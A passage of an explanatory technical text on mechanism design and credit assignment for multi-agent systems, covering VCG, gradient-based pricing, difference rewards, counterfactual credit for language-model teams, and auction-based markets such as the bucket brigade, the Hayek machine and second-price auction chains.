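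A planner seldom knows the rewards and transitions in advance. Lyu and colleagues' algorithm learns them from a fixed set of recorded episodes, without further interaction. It first learns a policy that does well for everyone. Then, for each agent, it estimates how well the others could have done under a policy that ignored that agent's interests. The second step is harder because such a policy may never have been run when the data was collected.

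The three guarantees hold only approximately. The welfare loss, the most a truthful agent can lose by joining, and the most an agent can gain by lying all shrink in proportion to K^(−1/3), where K is the number of recorded episodes. Halving the error therefore takes eight times as much data. This rate assumes that the records cover the relevant policies well and that the planner's function approximator can represent the true values. Where coverage is poor, the bounds grow, and an agent may profit from misreporting in the situations that are rare in the data.

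Either the planner or the agents must also bear the remaining uncertainty about the harm. Suppose A's job is now worth 9.5, so it should run, and the data are consistent with a harm to the others of between 8 and 10. Charging A 8 favours the agent and may collect less than the true harm of 9. Charging 10 protects the planner's revenue, but A then loses 0.5 by taking part. Lyu and colleagues leave this choice as a setting in the algorithm. They suggest that the seller should bear the uncertainty when it allocates public goods, while a profit-seeking company would prefer to pass it on to the agents.

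## Pricing actions by the gradient of a shared loss

Unlike VCG, Grassi's Mechanism-Based Intelligence needs no reports from the agents. The planner publishes a formula for the system loss, the agents act, and the planner tells each agent how much a small change in its action would reduce that loss. Each agent weighs this figure against its own marginal cost and adjusts its action. Grassi's paper first appeared in November 2025, and a later revision drops its strongest claim.

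### From a price to a payment

Suppose two agents each produce some output, and the planner wants ten units in total. The system loss is (x₁ + x₂ − 10)². Agent 1's work costs it x₁² and agent 2's costs it 2x₂², so

global loss = (x₁ + x₂ − 10)² + x₁² + 2x₂².

The planner quotes each agent a price equal to the negative gradient of the system loss, which is the rate at which the loss falls as that agent's output rises. Here the price is 2(10 − x₁ − x₂) for both agents. Agent 1's marginal cost is 2x₁ and agent 2's is 4x₂. Both equal the price when x₁ = 4, x₂ = 2 and the price is 8. The global loss is then 16 + 16 + 8 = 40, its minimum. The agents stop at six units in total because a seventh would raise their costs by more than it would reduce the system loss.

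In a larger system, the planner finds the prices by backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients when a neural network is trained. It starts from the final loss and works back through the stages, multiplying the rates of change. If a unit of final output reduces the loss by 8, and a later stage turns each unit from agent 1 into three units of final output, agent 1's price is 24. The planner uses these numbers only to show the agents what their actions are worth, whereas a training algorithm would use them to change a network's weights.

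If the planner paid each agent its output times the current price, producing more would lower the price on everything that agent makes. Agents 1 and 2 would therefore hold back, settling at about 2.7 and 1.8, and the global loss would be 43.8. The planner should instead pay for each successive bit of output at its own price. If agent 2 produces 2, agent 1's price falls from 16 for its first bit of output to 8 for its last, and its payment totals 48, which is exactly how much its work reduces the system loss, from 64 to 16.

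Adding up a gradient always recovers the change in the function itself, so the general form of the payment is

tᵢ = −L_system(x₁, …, x_N) + hᵢ(the other agents' actions).

This is a Groves transfer that makes each agent bear the whole system loss.

### Why the optimum is the only equilibrium

Agent i's payoff is tᵢ − Cᵢ(xᵢ). If it changes its action while the others keep theirs, neither hᵢ nor the others' private costs change, so agent i's payoff rises by exactly as much as the global loss falls. For example, if agent 1 cuts its output from 4 to 3, the system loss rises by 9 and the agent's own cost falls by 7. The global loss therefore rises by 2, from 40 to 42, and the agent's payoff falls by 2.

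This makes the scheme an exact potential game, in which an agent's gain from deviating alone always equals the change in a common function, here the negative of the global loss. No agent can gain by deviating alone from the minimum of the global loss, so that minimum is a Nash equilibrium.

There is no other equilibrium if the global loss is smooth and strictly convex (roughly, bowl-shaped). At any equilibrium, the loss must have zero slope in the direction each agent controls, or that agent would change its action. Because the loss is smooth, its slope is then zero in every direction, and a strictly convex function has at most one such point.

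### Holmström's theorem on teams

A simpler idea is to split the system loss between the agents. If each bears half, agent 1 produces about 2.9 and agent 2 about 1.4, and the global loss is 44.9. Each agent produces too little because half the benefit of its work goes to the other.

Bengt Holmström proved in 1982 that changing the shares does not help when team members choose their efforts privately and divide a joint result that depends smoothly on those efforts. No division that depends only on the joint result, and always adds up to it, makes the efficient efforts an equilibrium. With two agents and smooth shares, each agent must bear any extra loss in full to act efficiently, so the rates at which they bear it must add up to 2. But if their shares always add up to the loss, the rates add up to 1.

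Grassi's transfers avoid the theorem because they need not add up to the loss. With hᵢ set to zero, the planner charges each agent 16, or 32 in all, for a system loss of 16. Neither agent would join if it could stay out for free. A do-nothing baseline solves this problem by setting hᵢ to the system loss that would have resulted if agent i had produced nothing and the other had acted as it did. The planner then pays 64 − 16 = 48 to agent 1 and 36 − 16 = 20 to agent 2. After costs, the agents keep 32 and 12. The planner's payments and the remaining system loss total 68 + 16 = 84, which is less than the loss of 100 it would suffer if neither agent worked.

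The planner gains more than it pays here because the two agents' outputs are substitutes. Suppose instead that two agents each do half of a job that is worth 100 when finished and nothing otherwise. The job fails if either agent does nothing, so the planner, paying each agent relative to the do-nothing baseline, owes each of them 100 and spends 200 on a job worth 100.

Holmström's planner sees only the joint result, while Grassi's sees each action and can sometimes choose baselines under which the agents together pay exactly the system loss. This is impossible with two agents because the squared loss contains the product x₁x₂. The baseline h₁ may depend only on x₂, and h₂ only on x₁, so they cannot cancel that product. With three or more agents and the same kind of squared loss, it is possible because every product of two actions leaves out at least one other agent, whose baseline can cancel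 it.

Holmström's remedy was a group penalty. In the example, the agents could split the loss equally, with each also fined 3 if the system loss exceeded 16. Deviating alone from the optimum would save agent 1 at most 2.7 and agent 2 at most 1.6, less than the fine, so neither would deviate. But the planner must know the agents' costs in advance to set the right target of 16. Free-riding by both agents also remains an equilibrium, because the extra work either would need to do to avoid the fine alone would cost it more than the fine.

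### What the result assumes

Grassi had the arguments for the main theorems checked in the proof assistant Lean, assuming a few standard mathematical facts. Any doubts are therefore about whether a real system meets the theorems' assumptions.

The planner has to know the formula for the system loss, and Grassi takes it as given. If the planner needs 12 units but writes 10 in the formula, the agents will settle just as reliably on the wrong total.

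The loss must also be smooth. Suppose two agents each choose a setting, and every unit of mismatch between the settings costs the system 20. Each agent privately prefers a setting of 5, with costs (x₁ − 5)² and (x₂ − 5)². If both start at 0, an agent that moves alone saves at most 10 per unit but is charged 20. Both therefore stay at 0, with a global loss of 50, though moving together to 5 would reduce it to zero. This global loss is strictly convex, so smoothness is the only assumption that fails. Discrete choices, such as between two tools or two wordings of a message, have no gradient at all.

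The global loss must be convex in all the actions jointly, and Grassi points out that strictly convex private costs do not guarantee this. Suppose one agent's output multiplies the other's, as in a pipeline, so the system loss is (x₁x₂ − 4)² and the private costs are x₁² and x₂². If both agents produce nothing, neither can reduce the loss alone and both prices are zero. The global loss stays at 16, while the best possible value is 7, with both agents at about 1.7. In Grassi's simulation of a non-convex problem, the agents reached a local minimum that was 45% better than free-riding but 62% above the global minimum.

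Each agent's private cost must depend only on its own action. Suppose each unit agent 2 produces also costs agent 1 an extra 4, and the planner does not know this. The agents still produce 4 and 2, for a global loss of 48, although producing 4.4 and 1.2 would reduce the loss to 46.4. Delay on the shared server was also a cost that agents imposed on each other, and the planner could price it only because the load could be metered.

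The last assumption is that the agents adjust in small enough steps. In each round, every agent changes its action by the gap between its price and its marginal cost, multiplied by a step size. Starting from zero with a step size of 0.1, the two outputs go to 2 and 2, then 2.8 and 2.4, then 3.2 and 2.4, and eventually converge to 4 and 2. With a step size of 0.3, they jump to 6 and 6, fall to 1.2 and −2.4, rise to 7.2 and 7.2, and keep swinging more widely. In this example, the outputs converge only if the step size is below about 0.28. In general, the limit is 2 divided by an upper bound on the curvature of the global loss. If the agents adjust simultaneously, the planner has to announce a common step size, so it does need some information about private costs, namely an upper bound on their curvature.

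For a loss that depends on total output, the largest safe step shrinks as 1/N, because all N agents react to the same shortfall. Grassi found that the computation per round grew almost linearly with N up to ten million agents, but that the number of rounds also grew roughly in proportion to N. The total work therefore grows roughly as N², although the first version of the paper claimed linear scaling.

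Agents that optimise fully in every round can do worse than agents that take small steps. Suppose three agents each have a private cost of x² for producing output x. If all start at zero and adjust at once, each agent's best output is 5. That brings the total to 15, so each agent's best output is now zero, and the cycle repeats forever. The agents converge if they take turns.

Agents may also stop early if another step would gain them less than the effort of calculating it. If the step size is 0.1 and each step takes effort worth 0.1, the two agents in the main example stop once price and marginal cost are within 1 of each other. Stopping early does little harm in this case, because the global loss ends at most 0.35 above its minimum.

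### What the simulations add

Grassi compared the scheme with free-riding, in which each of N agents bears its own cost and 1/N of the system loss. The global loss under the scheme was 9.1 times lower with 100 identical agents, and 1.6 times lower with five producers in a simplified model of dividing electricity demand among power plants. It was 1.4 times lower in a layered network, where the prices had to pass back through several stages.

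These ratios depend heavily on the chosen costs. If 100 agents had to produce ten units in total and each had a private cost of x², the ratio would be about 25. With costs a tenth as large, it would be about 9, and in the two-agent example it is 1.12. The simulated agents are formulas that follow the update rule, so the results confirm the theory but don't show how a language model would respond to such prices.

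When the agents subtract their own costs, the planner does not need to know those costs, even if they change over time. But a planner that controls the components directly may have to include its own estimates of their costs in the loss. In Grassi's simulated test, a 10% error in all the costs raised the loss by only 0.001%, while underestimating a single cost by a factor of three raised it by 33%, because getting the relative costs wrong sends work to the wrong agent.

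### Why the guarantee is a Nash equilibrium

The first version of Grassi's paper claimed dominant-strategy incentive compatibility, but the revised version claims only a Nash equilibrium. The example shows why the weaker claim is correct. Agent 1's best output is (10 − x₂)/2, which is 4 if agent 2 produces 2, 5 if agent 2 produces nothing, and 1 if agent 2 produces 8. Agent 1 therefore has no dominant strategy, meaning an output that is best whatever agent 2 does. Each agent would have one if the system loss were a sum of separate terms, one for each agent, but then the agents would have nothing to coordinate.

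Under VCG, the planner adapts the outcome to what the other agents report. In Grassi's scheme, agent 1 must adapt its own action, so it needs to predict or observe what agent 2 does. Agent 1 also makes no report, so the revision makes no claim about truthful reporting. It leaves versions with reports, including one with AGV's expected-externality payments, to later work.

The first version also counted private costs twice. It set the price by the gradient of the global loss, which already includes the agent's own cost, and then had the agent subtract that cost again. In the example, both agents would act as if their work cost twice as much. They would produce 2.9 and 1.4, the same as if each bore half the system loss, and the global loss would again be 44.9. The revised scheme prices only the system loss. The revision also no longer relies on a comparison in which the scheme ran 50 times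 faster than a standard reinforcement-learning method.

### Steering the adjustment

The agents reach the equilibrium by reacting to one another, which a patient agent can exploit. Suppose the planner uses the do-nothing baseline and makes its payments once the outputs stop changing. Agent 1 has noticed that agent 2 always follows its price, so agent 1 sets its own output to 5 and holds it there. The price falls, and agent 2 settles at 1.7. Agent 1 now keeps 33.3 instead of 32, agent 2 keeps 8.3 instead of 12, and the global loss rises to 41.7. This works because agent 1's baseline depends on agent 2's output, which agent 1 can influence.

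With hᵢ set to zero, agent 1 would do the opposite and hold its output at about 3.1, so that agent 2 would raise its own to 2.3 and do more of the work. The global loss would be 41.4. Agent 1 profits because its transfer includes the system loss but not agent 2's private cost. This omission is harmless while agent 2's action is fixed, because agent 1 then cannot affect that cost.

The planner cannot easily detect either strategy. An agent that stops at 5 when the price is 6.7 behaves just like an honest agent whose private cost is ⅔x₁². Grassi's paper does not analyse this kind of manipulation.

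*A Truthful Mechanism Design for Distributed Optimisation Algorithms in Networks*, by Tianyi Zhong and David Angeli, addresses a closely related problem. Agents seek a joint decision by exchanging information with their neighbours over many rounds, and any agent can use a false cost function. The remedy is to also charge each agent for its effect on the others' costs, as VCG does. In the two-agent example, holding at 5 would then leave agent 1 with 25, while honest adjustment would leave it with 26.7.

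To calculate this charge without collecting everyone's full cost function, the network runs the search N + 1 times, once with all N agents and once with each agent left out. Each agent then states its cost at the resulting decisions. But what agent 2 says about the run without agent 1 affects only agent 1's payment. A malicious agent 2 could claim extremely low costs in that run, making agent 1 seem to have done enormous harm. Zhong and Angeli show that if all agents can do this, the only pure-strategy equilibria are those in which one agent takes part and the rest stay out.

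They therefore add a filter that checks whether all the gradients an agent submitted across all runs could come from a single convex cost function, and an agent that fails pays a penalty. If agents prefer not to risk setting off the filter, using their true costs is optimal up to a margin that shrinks as the search runs longer, and joining is worthwhile up to a similar margin. In a simulation, four electric vehicles coordinated their charging over a day. As one of them became more malicious, its own payoff fell faster than its victims' payoffs.

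The guarantee covers only false cost functions that an agent chooses before the search begins. It would apply if agent 1 imitated a cost of ⅔x₁² throughout, but not if agent 1 first tested how agent 2 reacted and then changed its behaviour. Zhong and Angeli leave such adaptive strategies to future work. Their mechanism also takes a lot of computation, since 100 agents need 101 searches.

### Difference rewards

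When the agents are learning programs, the baseline also affects how quickly they learn. In *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999) tested this on a version of a well-known puzzle about a crowded bar. Every week, each of 168 agents chose one of seven nights to go. A night was most valuable with six visitors, and its value fell sharply when more came. The agents learned only from the rewards they had received on the nights they had chosen.

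Under one rule, each night's visitors split that night's value equally. These rewards add up to the value of the whole week, as in Holmström's teams, and the agents spread evenly over seven overcrowded nights. Under a second rule, every agent received the value of the whole week. Under a third, each agent received a difference reward, equal to the week's value minus what it would have been if that agent had stayed at home. This reward applies the do-nothing baseline to a value instead of a loss.

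In a typical run, average weekly value after 2,000 weeks was 3.25 with equal division, 6.01 with the shared reward and 13.05 with the difference reward. The shared reward also led to the optimum, but took about 6,500 weeks, more than 30 times as long as the difference reward. Under the shared reward, each agent's reward depended on the choices of 167 others, so it was hard for an agent to see the effect of its own choice. The difference reward removed much of this noise. In the resulting solution, six agents chose each of six nights and the other 132 chose the seventh, which maximizes the total but is not the best outcome for the 132.

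Tumer and Wolpert explain in *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* that any baseline that does not depend on the agent's own action preserves the agent's incentives. They show that, under mild approximations, the baseline that makes learning easiest is the average result over the agent's own possible actions. To see the difference in the production example, suppose agent 1 tries an output of 4 while agent 2 varies between 1 and 3, and that agent 1 would otherwise produce 3 or 5 with equal probability.

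| Agent 2's output | Agent 1's reward with no baseline | With a do-nothing baseline | With an average-action baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −25 | 56 | 1 |
| 3 | −9 | 40 | 1 |

Here the do-nothing baseline leaves as much noise as no baseline at all, while the average-action baseline removes it entirely.

Tumer and Wolpert's experiment supports the same conclusion. Each agent decided whether to include one faulty measuring device in a group whose errors were meant to cancel out. With 100 agents, the average-action baseline gave the best results and the shared reward did poorly. With 1,000 agents, the average-action baseline did up to twenty times better than a simple search that kept any improvement it found. A baseline that fixed the agent's action at a preset value did not benefit from the additional devices in the same way.

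### Counterfactual baselines for language models

Researchers who train teams of language models compare whole messages because a planner cannot change a written message by a small amount and take a gradient. These methods address credit assignment, the problem of working out how much each component contributed to a joint result. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) connects several of them to difference rewards.

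Ben-Gal and Tong (2026), in *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs*, study systems in which several models each propose an answer and a router selects one. A common training rule rewards only the selected model. Suppose the router picks model 1 with probability 0.8 and model 2 otherwise. If both answers are correct, model 1 adds nothing, since model 2 would have succeeded without it, but it receives an average reward of 0.8. If only model 2 is correct, model 1 reduces the chance of success by 0.8 and receives a reward of zero. Ben-Gal and Tong prove that this rule trains each model to increase its own reward from being selected. The error in the training signal equals the reward the model takes from its competitors, which is the externality a Clarke payment would charge for.

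Giving every model the full reward removes the bias. Subtracting a baseline that doesn't depend on the model's own output leaves the average direction of training unchanged, so a baseline can help only by reducing noise. The remaining noise has three parts: noise that no baseline can remove, noise from the gap between the chosen baseline and the best one, and noise from errors in estimating the model's contribution. When Ben-Gal and Tong trained nine small models on school mathematics problems, the models learned faster from a signal based on removing one model at a time than from the shared reward, and could be trained at twice the learning rate. With three models, they found no difference between the signals, as we would expect if the benefit comes from filtering out the influence of other models.

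Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* that shared rewards can encourage free-riding when one model thinks and another solves. Their method compares the joint result with the result without one of the models. It often improved mathematical reasoning, but the gains varied between models and datasets. Holmström's theorem does not explain free-riding here, because training reward can be copied freely and each model can receive all of it. On Ben-Gal and Tong's analysis, the more likely cause is noise, which lets a model that contributes little receive the same reward as its partner.

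Removing a model also changes what the later models read. *The Trace Is the State* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by replacing a single message. Its method, C3, returns to the point where a model wrote the message, samples several alternatives from the same model, and lets the rest of the team finish the task after each one. A message's credit is its average result minus the average result of the alternatives.

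In a two-model team, C3 ran each alternative to the end four times and compared the resulting ranking with a reference ranking based on sixteen separate runs. The rank correlation was 0.69, close to the 0.73 between two such references. A critic (a model trained to predict the value of a message) reached only 0.29 after training on the same runs. Teams trained with C3 scored 8.28 percentage points higher on a mathematics benchmark than teams trained with MAGRPO, the stronger of the two comparison methods.

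C3's estimates are unbiased only if the record contains everything that affects what happens next, or if the rerun draws any random element afresh. If a model's message led to a purchase or changed an outside database, restoring the text does not undo the purchase or the change. Long workflows also leave fewer runs for each decision. For example, a budget of eight runs is too small to try two alternatives at each of five decisions.

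C3 measures credit against a baseline drawn from the model's own alternative messages, which makes that credit unsuitable as a payment to an agent that plans ahead. The training algorithm treats the baseline as fixed while it adjusts the model, so better messages become more likely. But if the model improves, its alternatives improve too, and its average credit remains zero. An independent agent paid this way would earn nothing on average however well it worked, so it would have no reason to bear any cost. A payment measured against the do-nothing baseline would still reward the agent for working, because the agent's own ability does not raise that baseline.

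## Auctioning the right to act among learned components

C3 works only if the planner can rerun a task from the middle, and Grassi's prices require a loss with a known gradient. A program that solves a long puzzle may offer neither. It may also take hundreds of steps before it earns any reward, and the planner then learns that the whole chain worked, but not which steps helped.

One solution is to make the components trade. To act next, a component must buy the task in its current state from the component that acted last. It then changes the task and sells it on. A component that leaves the task in a promising state gets a good price for it, even if the reward is still many steps away.

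### Holland's bucket brigade

*Properties of the Bucket Brigade Algorithm* (Holland, 1985) sets up a market among the rules of a program. A rule whose condition is met can post a message that triggers other rules or acts on the environment. Each rule has a strength, which works like a bank balance, and bids a fraction of it for the right to post. Rules with more specific conditions bid a larger fraction. The highest bidders post their messages and pay their bids to the rules whose messages triggered them. When the environment gives a reward, all the active rules split it equally.

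Suppose rules A, B and C act in that order, each starts with a strength of 80 and bids an eighth of its current strength, and C's action earns 100. In the first run, A and B each pay 10 and receive 10, while C ends with 170. In the second run, C bids 21.25, so B makes a profit. In the third, B bids more, so A profits too. Credit therefore takes about n repetitions to travel back n steps. Holland points out that it can take fewer if one rule, such as a general rule for "going home", stays active throughout the plan. That rule shares in the reward on arrival, so the next time it pays more to the rule that started the plan.

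The payments also drive out some freeloaders. Suppose a rule posts a message that C responds to but does not prepare the environment for C's action. C will often be unable to act, so the freeloader pays its own bid, receives nothing and gradually loses strength.

*Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy* (Baum and Durdanovic, 2000) argues that the equal split of the reward is a weakness because a rule can profit just by being active when the reward arrives, even if its action does harm. The paper also notes that programs of Holland's type rarely maintained chains of more than a few rules.

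### Property rights in the Hayek machine

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2025) recount in *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* that Jürgen Schmidhuber improved the scheme by requiring transactions to conserve credit, and that Eric Baum then enforced strict property rights. Baum's design, the Hayek machine, auctions the whole world to one agent at a time.

Each agent in the system is a short computer program with some wealth. It simulates its own actions, estimates the value of the state they would lead to, and bids that estimate or its entire wealth, whichever is less. The highest bidder buys the right to act from the previous owner, acts, and collects any reward plus the next winning bid. An owner can keep the right by outbidding everyone, at no cost because it pays itself. Rich agents create mutated copies of themselves, give them starting capital and take about a tenth of their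 profits. The system removes agents whose wealth falls below their initial capital, and a small tax on computation discourages slow programs.

Because money is conserved, payments between agents cancel out, and the agents as a group can gain only the reward they receive from the world. If the existing agents accept only profitable trades, a newcomer cannot profit at their expense, so it can profit only by increasing the total reward. Agents that accept bad trades lose money to others, but they soon go broke and disappear.

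Baum and Durdanovic tested this reasoning by breaking the economy's rules. In one set of runs, they drew the winner at random, with probabilities proportional to the bids, so an owner could no longer protect its property by outbidding the rest. The system then could not solve problems with more than six blocks, whereas the original could solve problems with hundreds. In another set, new agents arrived with money from outside, and agents learned to exploit this new source of money and stopped cooperating on the task. When taxes removed money too quickly, the economy collapsed into essentially random agents.

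Baum and Durdanovic tested the Hayek machine on a puzzle called Blocks World. The system moves coloured blocks between three stacks until one of them matches a fourth, and earns a reward only if it correctly declares that it has finished. In the best run, it solved almost 90% of problems with a target stack of 200 blocks, using chains of hundreds of agents. The best other method they tried reached eight blocks, on an easier version of the task. Both used a hand-written function that counted the correct blocks. Without it, the Hayek machine reached about 50 blocks and the other method reached four.

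The agents had specialised. A few removed wrong blocks, about a thousand added blocks in various ways, and others declared the job finished. Bids rose with the number of correct blocks, so the price measured progress.

The system did less well on other puzzles. It unscrambled about half of a Rubik's cube and then stalled, because the next useful piece of code was too long to find by mutation. It solved 15 of the 40 commercial problems in Rush Hour, a sliding-car puzzle, across all runs, and at most nine in a single run. Genetic programming, which evolves whole programs, solved none of the 40 in full.

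These experiments support the case for property rights and conservation of money, but they don't prove that the market finds the best sequence of actions. Baum, in *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots*, had found that the price comes to approximate the future reward from using an agent. But because winners pay their own bids, an agent that can predict its rivals' bids will offer less than the state is worth to it.

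### The second-price version

Chang, Kaushik and colleagues (2020), in *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning*, replaced this auction with Vickrey's second-price auction and proved that the best overall behaviour is then an equilibrium. Each of their components can perform one operation on the state. A round has four steps:

1. Every component observes the current state and submits a bid.
2. The highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid.
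3. The winner performs its operation and receives any immediate reward, minus its cost.
4. The new state goes to auction, and the winner of the previous round receives the highest bid.

The losers of a round get nothing, and the winner's payoff is

reward now + highest bid in the next auction − second-highest bid in this auction.

The proof relies on two quantities from reinforcement learning. A component's optimal action value is the total reward the system can expect if that component acts now and the system makes the best choice at every later step. The optimal state value is the highest of these action values.

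Suppose a two-step task pays 1 when finished, and the first step costs one component 0.3 and the second costs another 0.2. Winning the second auction is worth 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 to the second component. No auction follows, so this is an ordinary second-price auction, and bidding 0.8 is best whatever the others bid. The first component can therefore expect to sell its work for 0.8. After its cost of 0.3, the right to take the first step is worth 0.5 to it, so it bids 0.5. This equals the net earnings of the whole chain, 1 − 0.3 − 0.2.

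The same argument works backwards through any finite chain. If all later bids are truthful, the highest bid in the next auction equals the optimal value of the next state. Winning now is then worth the immediate reward plus that value, which is the component's optimal action value. Bidding this amount is best, as in any second-price auction. Each round therefore goes to the component with the highest action value, and the system follows the best policy.

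Before the last step, truth is best only if later bidders are truthful as well, so the result is a Nash equilibrium and not a set of dominant strategies. For a task with a fixed maximum length, it is the only equilibrium that survives when one repeatedly rules out weakly dominated bids, meaning bids that are never better than some alternative and sometimes worse. (Chang and colleagues also allow later rewards to count for less than immediate ones, which does not change the argument.)

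Like Grassi's prices, these travel backwards from the final result, but no one has to calculate a derivative. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh relate the two through a proposed market in which agents trade separate parts of the state instead of the whole world. If the operations are smooth and prices are stable, an agent can work out what to offer for its inputs by applying the chain rule to the prices of its outputs, which amounts to backpropagation.

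### Why the theorem needs clones

In the two-step example, suppose the next-best component at step two has a cost of 0.4. It bids 0.6, so the winner pays 0.6 for the right to act, which is worth 0.8. The planner must then decide how much the seller gets.

| Payment rule | Buyer pays | Seller receives | Seller's value for the start | Subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full bid to the seller | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
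| Second-highest bid to the seller | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Winner pays its own bid, lowered to just above 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 |

If the seller receives only 0.6, it values the start at 0.3. A rival route worth 0.4 then wins the first auction, even though the original route would have earned 0.5. Paying the seller the full bid lets the original route win but costs the planner 0.2. VCG ran a deficit in the buyer-seller trade for the same reason.

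Chang and colleagues avoid the choice by giving every component at least one exact clone. The clone of the best component at step two also bids 0.8, so the buyer pays the seller 0.8. At step one, the best component and its clone both bid 0.5. The price at each step now equals the optimal state value, and the planner pays no subsidy.

But every component also makes exactly zero profit. The one at step two pays 0.8, spends 0.2 and receives 1, while the one at step one pays 0.5, spends 0.3 and receives 0.8. This hardly matters if one owner built all the components and uses the credits only for training. *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (Gemp, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) points out that independent agents would have no reason to join, and that no owner would want to clone its own agent, because the clones would compete away its profit. Similar agents may be enough in practice,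 without exact clones, since *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* (Trivedi, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2026) finds that competition between them limits the loss of welfare.

Clones can also discourage components from bidding more than they value a state. Suppose two components value a state at 1 and 2. If the first bids 100 and the second bids 0, the wrong one wins and pays nothing. The second would have to pay 100 to win, so neither gains by changing its bid, and this is a Nash equilibrium. Clones do not rule it out in theory, because one component can bid 100 while all the others, including its own clone, bid 0. In most of the paper's experiments, however, clones shared a single bidding network. If a component learned to bid too much, its clone did too, so the winner had to pay the other's high bid.

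### The 2020 experiments

Chang and colleagues tested the scheme on small problems, with three or five training runs for each. They fixed the components' operations in advance and trained only the bidding. Each component drew its bid from a probability distribution produced by a neural network. Even clones with the same network could therefore submit different bids, so the choice of payment rule still mattered.

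The simplest test had one state and four actions, with rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Truthful components would bid these amounts. In each round, the experimenters left out some components at random so that those with lower rewards could sometimes win and learn the value of winning. Second-price auctions with clones produced bids closer to the true values, and better choices, than first-price or second-price auctions without clones.

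The next test was a chain of six states with a reward of 0.8 at the far end and a limit of 20 steps. Without clones, none of the payment rules led to the best policy. Under the two rules that conserved credit, bids fell almost to zero because hardly any of the final reward reached the earlier steps. With clones, the rule that passed on the second-highest bid led to the fastest learning and the bids closest to the correct values. When the winner paid the second-highest bid but the seller received the winner's full bid, a bubble formed even with clones, and the component that moved left outbid the one that moved right. This was probably because a winner could raise its bid without paying more, which inflated what the previous seller received.

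A third test reproduced the underpayment problem from the two-step example. The system could move back and forth between two states and earn 0.5 per step, or stay in one of them and earn 0.3. In the other state, only one component had a useful action, so the second-highest bid there was zero. A component that moved the system there earned 0.5 but received nothing for selling the new state. The component that kept the system where it was earned 0.3 and could sell the state back to itself for 0.5, so it bid 0.8 and won. Adding clones raised the price of the other state, and the system learned to earn more.

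In one of two larger tests with more complex operations, the auction chose among three pre-trained skills: opening a door, going to a green square and going to a blue square. After the experimenters moved the reward from green to blue, the auction adapted faster than a single network that chose among the same skills. Fewer of the auction's weights changed, and they changed by less. Chang and colleagues propose that local payments make the components easier to retrain separately, but regard the evidence as only suggestive.

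In the other test, the components had to undo the rotation and shift of an image of a handwritten digit so that a fixed classifier could recognise it. They earned 1 for a correct classification and averaged 0.933 (standard deviation 0.014). This shows that the auction can combine operations, but it was not compared with another learning method in this test.

### Components that look further ahead

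The theorem assumes that a component considers only the profit from its current transaction. A planner that trains its own components can arrange this by rewarding each transaction separately, but it has no such control over agents that belong to others.

Under the full-bid rule, an agent that plans two transactions ahead can take money from the planner even when every component has a clone. Suppose it buys the start for 0.5, spends 0.3 on the first step, and then bids 5 for the state it just produced. It receives 5 as the seller but pays only the second-highest bid, 0.8, as the buyer, and the planner must cover the difference of 4.2. Even if the agent can't complete the second step, it gains 3.4. A short-sighted component would never try this, because at step two it ignores the sale of its earlier work. The Hayek machine's results with outside money suggest that learning agents would eventually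 find such a loophole.

Passing the second-highest bid on to the seller removes that source of profit but leaves another. In the version without clones, the seller can secretly bid 0.75 for its own work. The buyer then pays 0.75 instead of 0.6, and the seller's value for the start rises to 0.45, enough to beat the rival route. Here the trick improves the outcome, but the seller has to guess the buyer's limit. If it bids more than 0.8, it ends up with a state it may be unable to finish.

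Collusion can undo the effect of the clones. If the two best components at step two have the same owner, one can bid 0.8 while the other doesn't bid. The price then falls to the outsider's bid of 0.6, the owner keeps 0.2, and the start is again worth only 0.3 to the component at step one. The clones have to compete with each other, so the planner needs to know who controls each of them, as it does when agents can use false names in a VCG auction.

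### Whether learners find the equilibrium

Even short-sighted, independent components have to discover the truthful bids by trial and error. *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) studied two no-regret learners in a long series of second-price auctions. A no-regret learner's average payoff approaches that of its best fixed action in hindsight. When the bidders valued the item at 1 and 0.5, truthful bidding would have given a price of 0.5, but the average price was about 0.27. The higher-value bidder soon learned to bid above 0.5 every time. The other then lost no matter what it bid, so it had no reason to keep its bids near 0.5.

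This affects only revenue in a single auction, since the right bidder still wins. But when a chain passes on the second-highest bid, the loser's bid determines how much the previous component earns. Once the runner-up at step two always loses, it no longer has a reason to keep bidding 0.6, so the previous component may earn even less than in the example, and the chain may follow an even worse route.

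Variation can prevent this. *Convergence Analysis of No-Regret Bidding Algorithms in Repeated Auctions* (2020) shows that bids converge to bidders' true values when those values are drawn afresh in every round, because each bidder then sometimes wins and sometimes loses. In *Randomized Truthful Auctions with Learning Agents*, Aggarwal, Perlroth and colleagues (2024) obtain the same result with fixed values by adding randomness to the auction, though the auction then occasionally chooses the weaker bidder. They find that without this randomness, the runner-up in a second-price auction learns to bid truthfully only if it learns faster than the winner. Chang and colleagues introduced similar variation in their first test by leaving out components at random.

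The learning algorithm also matters. Aggarwal and colleagues cite experiments in which agents trained by Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, behaved collusively in first-price auctions but learned to bid truthfully in second-price ones.

These results all apply to bidders that know what winning is worth to them. In a chain, that value depends on the bids of later components, which are also still learning, so a component may be adapting to prices that will soon change. Chang and colleagues leave open when such a group will reach the equilibrium.

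## Markets that coordinate language-model agents

Each component in Chang and colleagues' experiments could perform only a limited operation, such as rotating an image. A language model can attempt almost anything a prompt describes, so a market of them might handle research questions, mathematics or programming. Usually, a central model called an orchestrator splits up the task and assigns the parts. Strange Loop Canon's *Why Coase needs Hayek* describes an informal experiment in which having a frontier model manage other models cost four times as much as letting them compete, and produced worse results.

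Two systems from 2026 replace the orchestrator with a chain of auctions. In Economy of Minds, each agent's bid is fixed, and agents that lose money are removed. In the system built by Gemp and colleagues at Google DeepMind, agents learn what to bid.

### Economy of Minds

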